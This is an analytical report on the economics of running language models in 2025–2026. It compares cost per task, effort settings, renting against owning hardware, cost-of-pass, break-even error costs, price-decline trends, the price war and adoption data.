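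On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared the ten highest-scoring models on its Intelligence Index. Cost per task varied more than 13-fold, from $0.96 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to $13.04 for Claude Fable 5.1. Paying more added little to the score at the top of the index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at $10.04 per task, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27.

Muse Wonder is a poor baseline for judging Muse Ember's cost of $0.14 per task. It costs fifty times as much as Muse Ember, while GPT-6.1 Sol scores 11 points higher than Muse Wonder for less than a fifth of its price. Sol costs about nine times as much as Muse Ember and scores 19 points higher. The rural clinic could therefore get better analysis for about $1.13 more per task, and the improvement would be much larger than the 8 points it would gain from Muse Wonder.

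Muse Ember, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna have the same prices for input and output tokens, the two prices that companies advertise most, yet Muse Ember costs a third as much per task as Haiku for the same score. According to Artificial Analysis, this is because Muse Ember writes roughly a third as many output tokens and its cached input, which makes up most of the cost of agent tasks, is 60% cheaper.

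Effort settings matter about as much as the choice of model, and a cheap model at high effort can be better value than an expensive one at low effort. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.98 per task at low effort and $10.04 at maximum, and its score rises from 35 to 58. The low setting is poor value, at least for tasks like these. Muse Ember scores about the same for a seventh of the price, and GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum effort costs 29 cents more than Opus at low effort and scores 20 points higher.

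Effort also matters more on the current index than on its predecessor. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings grew from 10 to 20 points, probably because the new tasks are longer and harder. On OckBench's short questions, raising GPT-5.5's effort from medium to the highest setting added only four points but increased the cost of the run from $28 to $80.

### Computation and mixture-of-experts models

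Prices also reflect profit margins and discounts, so some researchers count arithmetic operations instead. A rough rule is:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) uses a more detailed version of this rule to compare 19 open models on five tests of mathematics and science. Mixture-of-experts models were the most accurate for a given amount of computation, especially on the harder tests. These models use less computation per token, so they can reason for longer with the same total.

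Dense models with 1 to 8 billion parameters sometimes matched dense ones with more than 30 billion by reasoning at length, and still used less computation. But on every test, more computation hardly helped beyond a certain point, which came earlier on easy tests than on hard ones. Prucs and colleagues also found that 97% of the models used more computation on their wrong answers than on their right ones. Frequent errors therefore raise a weak model's cost per correct answer, especially since its wrong answers usually cost more than its right ones.

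More recent figures show a large advantage for a mixture-of-experts model. In *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English-Swedish Medical Question Answering* (2026), Qwen3.8 27B needed about 17 times as much computation per question as GPT-OSS 120B when both reasoned before answering, although Qwen has less than a quarter as many parameters. It has about five times as many active parameters, and longer answers presumably account for most of the rest.

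A model that uses less computation can still cost more to run. By the rough rule, Qwen3.5-9B used more than twice as much computation on OckBench as the 397-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, yet its run cost less than a third as much. One likely reason is that a provider has to keep all 397 billion parameters in expensive memory.

### Renting and owning

Counting only hardware and electricity, owning a machine pays off after this many million tokens:

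break-even volume = hardware cost ÷ (rental price − electricity cost per million tokens)

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, put an Nvidia RTX 5090, a consumer card with 32 GB of memory, at $2,000. They assume that it draws 575 watts and generates 180 tokens per second with Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model. A million tokens then take 1.54 hours and, at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, $0.13 of electricity. A newer model of similar design, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, cost about $1.00 per million output tokens to rent, by the OckBench figures. If it runs at the same speed:

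$2,000 ÷ ($1.00 − $0.13) = 2,300 million tokens

The card would take about five months to generate that many tokens running day and night, or 22 months at 160 hours a month. A clinic that asks 100 questions a day would take 11 years, assuming each question uses 5,700 tokens, as medical exam questions did with Qwen 3.5 9B. The estimate understates the cost of owning because it leaves out the rest of the computer, and it understates the cost of renting because it leaves out the charge for input tokens.

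Pan and colleagues are much more optimistic, finding that small models pay for themselves in 0.3 to 3 months. They compare the cost of the card with the cost of using frontier models such as GPT-5, rather than of renting the same small model, so part of the saving comes from accepting a weaker model. They also assume that the card is busy throughout the working day and generates around 100 million tokens a month, yet they recommend this option to firms that use fewer than 10 million. At that volume, their 2.5-month estimate for Qwen3-30B against GPT-5 becomes more than two years.

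Owning the card looks better if many people share it, because it can process many requests at once. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, measured electricity costs of $0.001 to $0.04 per million tokens when the card was shared this way. Adding the hardware cost, spread over two years, raises the total to between $0.02 and $0.09. They estimate that the hardware pays for itself in under four months at 30 million tokens a day, about fifty times what the clinic in the example uses.

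The cost of larger machines also depends mainly on how busy they are. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) calculates the cost of a $285,000 server with eight data-centre cards, including interest, maintenance and hosting but not electricity. Each hour of useful work costs $1.90 per card if the cards are busy 90% of the time, $2.40 at 70% and $3.40 at 50%. Extending the calculation to 10% gives about $17. Low use is common because owners have to buy enough capacity for the busiest hour, as imec's *How many devs* points out. GEICO's *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive* adds that internal and experimental projects, for which owning hardware can look like the obvious choice, often have too little traffic to keep a card busy.

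Staff time is the least certain item. AI Tech Connect's *The breakeven nobody calculates before they self-host* estimates 10 to 20 hours of an engineer's time per month, or $750 to $3,000, without naming a source. Even at $750, the RTX 5090 in the example would have to generate 860 million tokens a month to cover the engineer's time, but at 180 tokens per second it can generate at most about 470 million. A firm has to count this cost, although a hobbyist who enjoys the work can ignore it.

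A cheap hosted model can also remove the savings from owning hardware. Digital Applied's *Self-Hosting Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) estimates that one Nvidia H100 data-centre card breaks even at 5.7 billion tokens a month against DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared with 256 million against a model in GPT-5's class. The source is a consultancy's blog, but the calculation is plausible. At DeepSeek's output price, 5.7 billion tokens cost about $1,600, close to a month's cost for one card in the server example. DeepSeek V4 Flash wouldn't fit on a single H100 even at 4 bits per parameter, so the owner would also be running a smaller model.

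Running a model on hardware you already own is clearly cheaper for simple, high-volume work. In *Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing*, a small Microsoft model on an old laptop graphics card answered questions about sensor readings with about one token each. For 100,000 readings a day, the electricity cost 6.4 cents, while GPT-5.4 mini would have cost $32.10. Owned hardware is less suited to long reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote about 58,000 tokens per OckBench question, which would take more than five minutes at 180 tokens per second.

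For most small users, then, confidentiality is a better reason to buy hardware than saving money.

### Cost-of-pass

A model can fail most tasks and still cost less per correct answer than a more accurate one. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), a model plays the clinician with a simulated patient. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 7.5% of cases at $0.02 per case, or $0.27 per success. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 28.8% at $0.20 per case, or $0.69 per success.

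Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, address this by including a human expert in the comparison. Their cost-of-pass is the cost per correct answer on a single problem, and is infinite if the model never solves it. The *frontier* cost-of-pass is the lowest figure among all available models and the expert, whom they assume to be nearly always right, so it never exceeds the expert's fee. They average this figure across the problems in a test, so each problem that the models can't solve contributes an expert's fee to the average.

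A simplified calculation shows how much this changes the clinical example. Suppose a doctor charges $20 per case and takes over whenever the model fails. The average case then costs $0.02 + 92.5% × $20 = $18.52 with Luna and $0.20 + 71.2% × $20 = $14.44 with Claude Opus 5.5. Opus saves about $4 per case, even though its model cost per success is higher. GPT-6 Astra cost more than either model, at $1.09 per case on the same test, but succeeded in only 24.3% of cases, so its average case would cost $16.23, more than with Opus.

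Erol and colleagues found the same pattern in models from 2024 and early 2025. For adding two-digit numbers, Llama 3.1 8B cost about a four-hundredth as much as OpenAI's reasoning model o1. With an expert as the fallback, problems from the 2024 AIME contest cost an average of $15.33 with the small Llama model and $2.03 with o3-mini, a later OpenAI reasoning model. The small model costs more on hard problems because the expert has to solve so many of them.

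Erol and colleagues conclude that small models were the most cost-effective for basic arithmetic, large ones for questions that need knowledge, and reasoning models for difficult mathematics. The second category is somewhat less clear in their own figures, because the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini had the two lowest costs on the GPQA-Diamond science questions. The models they tested are obsolete, but the advice to choose by type of task fits the newer evidence well.

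All these figures assume that somebody notices when the model has failed. Otherwise the expert never takes over.

### What an error costs

If nobody catches a wrong answer, the buyer pays for its consequences. The full expected cost of a task is then:

full cost = cost per task + (1 − accuracy) × loss from one error

Setting the full costs of two models equal gives the loss at which the dearer one starts to pay:

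break-even loss = extra cost per task ÷ gain in accuracy

In the medical exam study, Nananukul and Kejriwal found that the cheapest models gained accuracy quickly with price, rising 22 points between $0.05 and $0.27 per thousand questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.27, was right 86.8% of the time. The best model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, cost seven times as much, $1.92, and was right 88.3% of the time. The extra $1.65 per thousand questions therefore prevents 15 errors:

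$1.65 ÷ 15 = $0.11 per error

The sevenfold price is worth paying for a gain of 1.5 points if a wrong answer does more than 11 cents of damage, and in medicine nearly any would. The leading models' results were too close for this test to separate them reliably, but that hardly affects the conclusion. If the true gain were only half a point, the higher price would break even at 33 cents of damage per wrong answer.

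| Test | Cheaper model | Dearer model | Extra cost per task | Gain in points | Break-even loss per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams, no answer choices | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.0012 | 7.0 | $0.02 |
| Medical exams, with choices | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.7 Plus | $0.0017 | 1.5 | $0.11 |
| KlinikeBench | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.11 | 9.9 | $1.11 |
| AIME 2026 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Fable 5 | $0.19 | 6.7 | $2.89 |
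| OckBench | GPT-5.5, medium | GPT-5.5, xhigh | $0.26 | 4.0 | $6.43 |
| KlinikeBench | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5 | $0.10 | 0.6 | $17 |

The AIME row is the least reliable, because its whole gain is two problems: in Moon's test, Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 and GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28. The 0.6-point gain in the last row may also be noise, and by November there was little reason to choose Opus 5 for it, since that model was older and more expensive. Still, most of these thresholds are below the cost of a minute of a professional's time. When mistakes matter and nobody checks the answers, the more accurate model is usually worth its higher price. The cheap model is the better choice for tasks like sorting product reviews, where a wrong label costs almost nothing.

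The same calculation can justify methods that look wasteful by cost-of-pass. Erol and colleagues found that majority voting rarely justified its cost. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that the best committee of four models, chosen after the results were known, was 1.1 points more accurate than the best single model at 3.1 times its price. The extra cost is about 37 cents per error prevented, which a hospital should be willing to pay. A committee chosen in advance would do somewhat worse, and a vote of all twelve models was no better than the best single model.

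The formula's main weakness is that it treats all errors as equally harmful. Two models with the same accuracy can make very different mistakes. In the cancer study, for example, GPT-5.5 took unjustified action far more often than the cheaper, more cautious models. A buyer who knows how often each model makes a dangerous mistake should use that rate instead of overall accuracy.

On long tasks, the price differences are large enough that whether a stronger model is worth it depends on who is paying. A rough estimate can be made by treating index points as percentages of tasks solved, although they aren't. On that basis, moving from Muse Ember to GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about $6 per error prevented, and moving from Sol to Claude Opus 5.5 would cost between $200 and $300. An investment bank could justify both upgrades for a large deal. A rural clinic could probably justify the first for a difficult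 diagnosis, but seldom the second.

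## Price records since 2023

The price of any given level of model ability has fallen steeply since 2023, so a clinic that can't justify paying for a stronger model today may be able to next year. Published estimates of the decline range from about 5-fold to 900-fold a year, and much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure it.

### How to measure a price decline

The usual method is to fix a benchmark score, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fit a trend to those prices. The table uses data from Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (March 2025). It lists record-low prices for models that at least match GPT-4's score of 33% on the GPQA-Diamond science questions. Each price is an average of the input and output token prices, weighted three to one.

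| Date | Cheapest model so far | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The whole period is 1.75 years, so the fall per year is:

(first price ÷ last price)^(1 ÷ years) = ($37.50 ÷ $0.12)^(1 ÷ 1.75) = 27

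Epoch AI reports 40 for the same data because it fits a line through all six points. That line runs from $53 to $0.08, which is steeper than the actual fall. The threshold is also low, given that a model guessing among the four options on each GPQA-Diamond question would score 25%.

Epoch AI's estimates of the price decline range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, across six benchmarks and several score thresholds. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell most slowly, from $2.00 to $0.07 over 19 months. The price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA-Diamond fell fastest, from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months. That is a drop of about 60-fold, based on four models. The 900-fold figure assumes the same pace for a full year, and no price in the data fell that much within twelve months. Epoch AI warned that the fastest drops were recent and might not last.

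The choice of trend line affects the estimated price decline nearly as much as the choice of period. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, a 2025 analysis, fitted three kinds of line to the cost of solving 19 unusual programming tasks. The estimated decline was 33-fold a year when the line minimised errors in price, 146-fold when it minimised errors in time, and 65-fold when it minimised both. On a second coding benchmark with a shorter record, the same three methods gave 31-fold, about 3,200-fold and 365-fold.

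### The Price of Progress

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT (2026) got much lower figures in *The Price of Progress*, first published in November 2025 and revised in March 2026. They calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using only models on the cost-accuracy frontier at the time.

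| Benchmark | Fall in cost per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Practice AIME contests (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The programming estimate rests on 13 data points and is compatible with no fall at all.

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figures are lower than Epoch AI's. Reasoning models write far more tokens than their predecessors, so the cost of running a test falls more slowly than the price of a token. The study covers April 2024 to November 2025, so it misses the first year after GPT-4, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. It also includes almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI's analysis, so any one release affects its results less. The first reason matters most to buyers, who need to know what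 a whole task will cost.

Like Epoch AI, the researchers found that how fast prices fall depends heavily on the level of ability. The cost of reaching the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. Someone who needs only a basic model has therefore gained much less from recent price cuts than someone who needs a good one.

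#### Algorithms, hardware and competition

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to explain why costs fell. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should already keep its price close to the cost of running it. If so, falling prices for open models reflect better technology, and any additional fall across all models reflects shrinking profit margins. They divided the open-weight trend by the improvement in hardware to get the part due to algorithms, which here includes better training data and distillation.

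| Source of the fall per year | GPQA-Diamond | Practice AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| All three multiplied | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The algorithms figure depends little on the hardware estimate. The study assumes that hardware costs fall 30% a year, which is equivalent to a 43% annual rise in performance per dollar. Epoch AI (2026) now estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. Using that estimate lowers the contribution of algorithms only slightly, to a factor of about 3.1.

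The evidence for the competition figure is much weaker. The confidence intervals for open models and for all models overlap widely on both tests, so the true effect could be zero. The method also assumes that hosts of open models never sell at a loss to win customers, but start-ups funded by investors sometimes do.

### Estimates from 2026

In August 2026, CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* applied the fixed-score method to Artificial Analysis' cost per task. It found that a level of ability that cost $1.22 per task in February cost $0.022 six months later, a 56-fold fall. It puts the fall over a full year at about 30-fold. CatalystNeuro, a scientific software company, looked into prices because it wanted a model to read about ten thousand papers and check whether each had reused a shared dataset. The job cost a little over $100 in August, compared with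 several thousand dollars in March.

Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) links to a companion estimate that a task costing 79 cents with GPT-5 at its launch in August 2025 cost about 2 cents by the end of October 2026. That is a fall of roughly 20-fold a year.

Both estimates are well above the MIT figures, and both periods include the price war of summer 2026. CatalystNeuro's six-month figure is especially sensitive to the price war. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% three weeks before the analysis, so if Luna was the cheapest model at that level, one business decision accounts for a factor of five.

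Newer figures from the same index show why price trends measured over short periods mislead. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 36 for $0.41 per task in early October, and Muse Ember scored about the same for $0.14 about five weeks later. If prices kept falling threefold every five weeks, models would be about 100,000 times cheaper after a year, which is absurd. Prices fall in steps when new models come out, so an estimate that starts just before one step and ends just after another will greatly overstate the rate of decline.

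Other checks give lower rates. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). The cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much. A record of token prices alone would therefore have shown an increase.

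Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, cites data from Vercel, which passes developers' requests on to many models. Its customers paid 57% less per token on average in October than in April, which is also a fall of about fivefold a year. This average doesn't hold model ability fixed, so it is a looser check than FrontierMath.

A buyer can therefore reasonably plan on the price of a fixed level of ability falling 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Prices fell at a rate of 20-fold to 30-fold a year in 2026, but partly because companies cut their profit margins, which they can't do indefinitely.

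### Ord and Denain on the cost of reasoning

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reasoning models bring a recurring cost that earlier models didn't. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but somebody has to pay for the tokens a model writes each time it answers. Reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so in Ord's view its gains make each use more expensive.

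Ord also thinks developers can't easily solve this with more training. He cites a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the model write 100 times as much raised its score on the AIME mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. Training it with 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the larger gain would take 10,000 times as much training.

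Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI accepts that longer outputs are expensive at first but doubts they will stay expensive. Developers can distil a large model's reasoning into a smaller one, train models to reason more concisely, and run them on better chips. Denain estimates, very roughly, that a given capability gets 5 to 10 times cheaper each year. At that rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later.

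Denain also points out that OpenAI's chart has few data points and no numbers on its horizontal axis, and that better training methods can steepen the curve. These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 10,000, but they don't refute Ord's point about the cost of each use.

Denain concedes that the decline may slow. Models below a certain size may never become good agents, however well developers distil them, and heavily distilled models seem more brittle. They also tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks, so benchmark-based trends may overstate the savings on real work. VibeThinker-3B's performance is consistent with this. It nearly matched much larger models in contest mathematics but did poorly on simple logic puzzles.

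The two positions are compatible, and the MIT study has evidence for both. The cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best available model on the same tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, tokens become 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, so the record score costs 10 times as much as before. On GPQA-Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per question.

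According to Woolf, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29 at $2 and $10. Sol scores 55 on Artificial Analysis' index and Astra 57, so the price per token for nearly the same ability fell to a fifth in under four weeks. But the list price of top models hardly moved over the summer. Claude Fable 5 in June, Claude Fable 5.1 in September and Astra all launched at $10 and $50.

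Frontier use became cheaper in one respect, because Anthropic charged a quarter as much for cached input on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. Woolf estimates that this cut the cost of agent work by 70% to 75%, but that would be true only if cached input made up nearly the whole bill. If cached input makes up 98% of the *tokens*, and the rest is split evenly between uncached input and output, the saving is just under half, because output tokens cost much more than cached ones.

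Which argument matters more depends on the work. A clinic reading routine test results needs a fixed standard of accuracy, and its costs should keep falling as Denain expects. An investment bank competing with other banks may need whatever model is best that month, and it will keep paying frontier prices.

### Open and closed models at each budget

In an October 2026 analysis, Village, a company that sells data tools, counted how often the most capable model within a given budget was open-weight. It used 201 budgets per task, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1% to three times the cost of GPT-5 at high effort. GPT-5 cost 79 cents, so the budgets ran from about 0.8 cents to $2.40.

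| Date | Budgets where an open-weight model is the best buy |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7% |
| September 2025 | 52% |
| December 2025 | 30% |
| March 2026 | 26% |
| June 2026 | 41% |
| September 2026 | 20% |
| 31 October 2026 | 3% |

Single releases explain the peaks. In June, DeepSeek V4 Flash alone won nearly a third of all budgets. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra then won most of the budgets that open models had held. By the end of October, nearly all the remaining open-weight wins were at the lowest budgets, where Google's small Gemma 4 E4B was one of the two main winners.

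Village suggests three reasons. Closed developers can distil their own frontier models, while their terms generally bar competitors from doing so. They release model families that cover nearly every price, and OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models account for 11 of the 21 points on Village's cost-accuracy frontier. They may also serve each request more cheaply because of their larger scale. Lower profit margins would also explain the pattern, but Village doesn't consider them.

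#### How far to trust the 3%

The measure exaggerates swings because only the best model at each budget counts. An open model one point behind a closed one at the same price adds nothing to the open-weight share, although a buyer would hardly notice the difference. The share also depends on the range of budgets. Widening the range to run from 0.3% of GPT-5's cost to ten times that cost raises the open-weight share to 16%, because tiny open models score highest at almost every budget below the original range.

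Village estimated both the scores and the costs from other organisations' tests. The costs are for hosted models, so the analysis leaves out firms that could run an open model more cheaply on their own heavily used hardware.

Independent evidence supports the general pattern better than the exact figure. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025 open models made up much of the low-cost and mid-cost frontier on GPQA-Diamond, while closed models made up the most accurate end. That fits the large open-weight shares Village gives for late 2025. OpenAI's own chart, which Woolf reproduces, suggests that GPT-5.6 Luna would have been worse value than DeepSeek V4 Pro without its price cut in July.

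An open model can still be the best buy for particular tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, was among the more accurate models in the medical exam study. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also scores higher than GPT-6 Luna on Artificial Analysis' index, 33 compared with 28, so a different mix of tests could give open models a larger share than Village does.

Releases since October have probably not restored the open-weight share. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46 on the index, so it can be the best buy only at budgets below $1.27 per task, the cost of GPT-6.1 Sol. Muse Ember, a closed model that costs $0.14, scores higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

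### The price war and whether low prices will last

The price war began with subscriptions and soon spread to the prices developers pay. In June 2026 Google cut its entry-level plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). On 22 September OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other, according to Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026).

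The cheapest models had the largest price cuts. The table uses prices from Woolf's timeline, and its last column gives the cost of ten million tokens in Artificial Analysis' usual 7:2:1 mix of cached, input and output tokens.

| Model and date (2026) | Input | Cached | Output | Ten million mixed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 26 June | $1.00 | $0.10 | $6.00 | $8.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, 30 July | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 | $1.74 |
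| GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $0.77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, April | $0.14 | $0.0028 | $0.28 | $0.58 |

The price of OpenAI's cheap tier fell by a factor of 11 in under three months, but it is still a third higher per token than DeepSeek V4 Flash's was in April. 凤凰网's *中美AI大模型竞争加剧* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the July cuts as a response to DeepSeek and Kimi K3. OpenAI also cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, which took it below Kimi K3's, but did not cut the price of its flagship, which open models didn't compete with.

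PitchBook notes that a price cut reduces profit unless better hardware or fuller use of it makes up the difference. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in July, only five weeks after announcing the model. Serving costs seldom fall that much in five weeks, so most of the cut probably came out of OpenAI's margin. The new price may still cover the cost of serving Luna, in which case the old price included a margin of at least 80%. Anthropic, by contrast, attributes the lower price of Claude Opus 5.5 to the model needing less computation than Opus 5.

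#### Anthropic's accounts

Company accounts are better evidence, and Anthropic published its own when it filed to go public. The research firm Sacra reports that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $17.0 billion. That is 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. The nine-month total implies about 71 cents in the first quarter.

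These sums include research and training as well as serving customers, so serving customers must have cost less than 58 cents in computing per dollar of revenue. On average, then, Anthropic was not selling below the cost of computation. This is consistent with Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), which puts the overall gross margin at roughly 50%, based on figures that Anthropic showed investors.

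An average can hide losses on individual products, though, and a company could sell a cheap model at a loss and recover the money from its flagship model. The third-quarter figures also cover barely a week at the prices announced on 22 September, so they can't show whether Anthropic still makes money at those prices.

Anthropic's overall profit is less secure. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic mainly blamed the $5 billion it spent on expensive short-term computing contracts.

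Even the second-quarter profit was partly due to a supplier's discount. SpaceX charged Anthropic a reduced rate in May and June, according to the newsletter Analytics Drift. The full rate is $1.25 billion a month, so a 39% discount over those two months would equal the entire profit. The size of the actual discount isn't public, and this kind of subsidy doesn't appear in the price lists that customers compare.

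*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic has also committed to spend $895 billion, mostly on computing, while its customers can leave at any time. This could push prices down or up. If demand slows, Anthropic will still have to pay for idle machines, so it will be better off selling their use at almost any price above the cost of electricity. In the longer run, it will need to recoup the spending, which *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) calculates will take annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars. That gives Anthropic a strong reason to raise prices if competition weakens.

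Anthropic's accounts contain no information about Muse Ember or GPT-6 Luna, the cheap models that matter most to a small buyer. Meta can use advertising revenue to cover a loss, and it already gives large discounts on one model to customers who share their data.

Open weights limit how much buyers could lose if these prices don't last. DeepSeek can't withdraw the copies of V4 Flash that others have already downloaded, and any company with suitable hardware can keep offering it. If OpenAI raised the price of GPT-6 Luna to the $1 and $6 that its predecessor cost in June, customers could switch to V4 Flash, which was the best buy at nearly a third of budgets that month. They would have a less capable model but keep most of the price decline since 2023.

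## Data on who uses cheap models and who can afford them

Software developers moved quickly to cheap models in 2026. But more than four in five working-age people don't use AI, and the gap in use between rich and poor countries was still growing in the spring.

### Demand as prices fell

When a price falls, total spending rises only if use grows more than enough to offset the drop. Vercel's customers paid 57% less per token, for example, so their bill would rise only if they bought more than 2.3 times as many tokens (1 ÷ 0.43).

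Use across the industry seems to have grown that fast. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reports that the trading firm Citadel Securities told clients in September that cheaper tokens were driving extra use and that overall AI spending was rising. Most of the growth could have come from existing customers rather than new ones, because agents need far more tokens per job than chatbots do. Models also improved over the same months, so lower prices probably explain only part of the growth.

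OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, has the best public record of which models developers choose. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Google's models had the most weekly requests for 51 weeks, until DeepSeek's overtook them on 3 August. DeepSeek's requests had grown 12.6-fold since September 2025 and Google's threefold. In August, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

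OpenRouter's data exclude people who use the ChatGPT app or buy directly from OpenAI. Its customers probably care more about price than most, since they pay for a service that makes switching easy. Token counts overstate the popularity of wordy models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the number of requests is a better measure.

These figures are good evidence that many developers choose cheap models, but they provide almost no evidence about the use of small ones. DeepSeek's models are far too big to run on a laptop, and people who run Qwen3.8 27B on a laptop send no requests to OpenRouter. The use of small models is therefore the hardest to measure.

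A survey of developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Open models made it into finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to poor tools rather than the models' ability. The survey partly supports that view, since only 17% of developers complained about performance, while 27% complained about infrastructure costs and 24% about maintenance. But performance complaints may be low because developers already kept open models away from the hardest jobs, and Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it has an interest in this explanation.

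### When people use the strongest models

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) shows that Opus, the company's most capable line of models at the time, handled 54% of sessions in Claude Code, its programming agent. Opus handled only 10% of conversations in the chat app and in Cowork, an agent for office work.

Nine in ten of those conversations therefore ran on cheaper models. This fits the idea that everyday questions don't need a frontier model, although many users may have accepted the default or had no access to Opus on their plan. Explanations were the most common result, at 17% of conversations. In work conversations, a typical explanation took about a fifth as many tokens as the median conversation.

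The data cover only Claude's users, who are far from typical. In a linked survey of about 9,700 of them, roughly 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

### Adoption by country and income

Microsoft estimates each quarter what share of people aged 15 to 64 have used a generative AI product. In the second quarter of 2026, the figure was 18.8% worldwide, 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The worldwide figure rose one point from the previous quarter, and the gap between North and South widened.

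| Economy | Share using AI, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 40.6% |
| United States | 33.0% |
| Japan | 24.7% |
| Thailand | 13.4% |

The figures for the Emirates and Thailand come from RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site. 凤凰网 reports 70.1% for the Emirates, but that is the first-quarter figure in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

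Most AI users appear to live in the South, despite its lower rates of use. If Microsoft weights its averages by population, about 79% of the world's working-age people and about two-thirds of AI users live there. This is consistent with the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), which finds that more than half the users of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025 were in developing countries.

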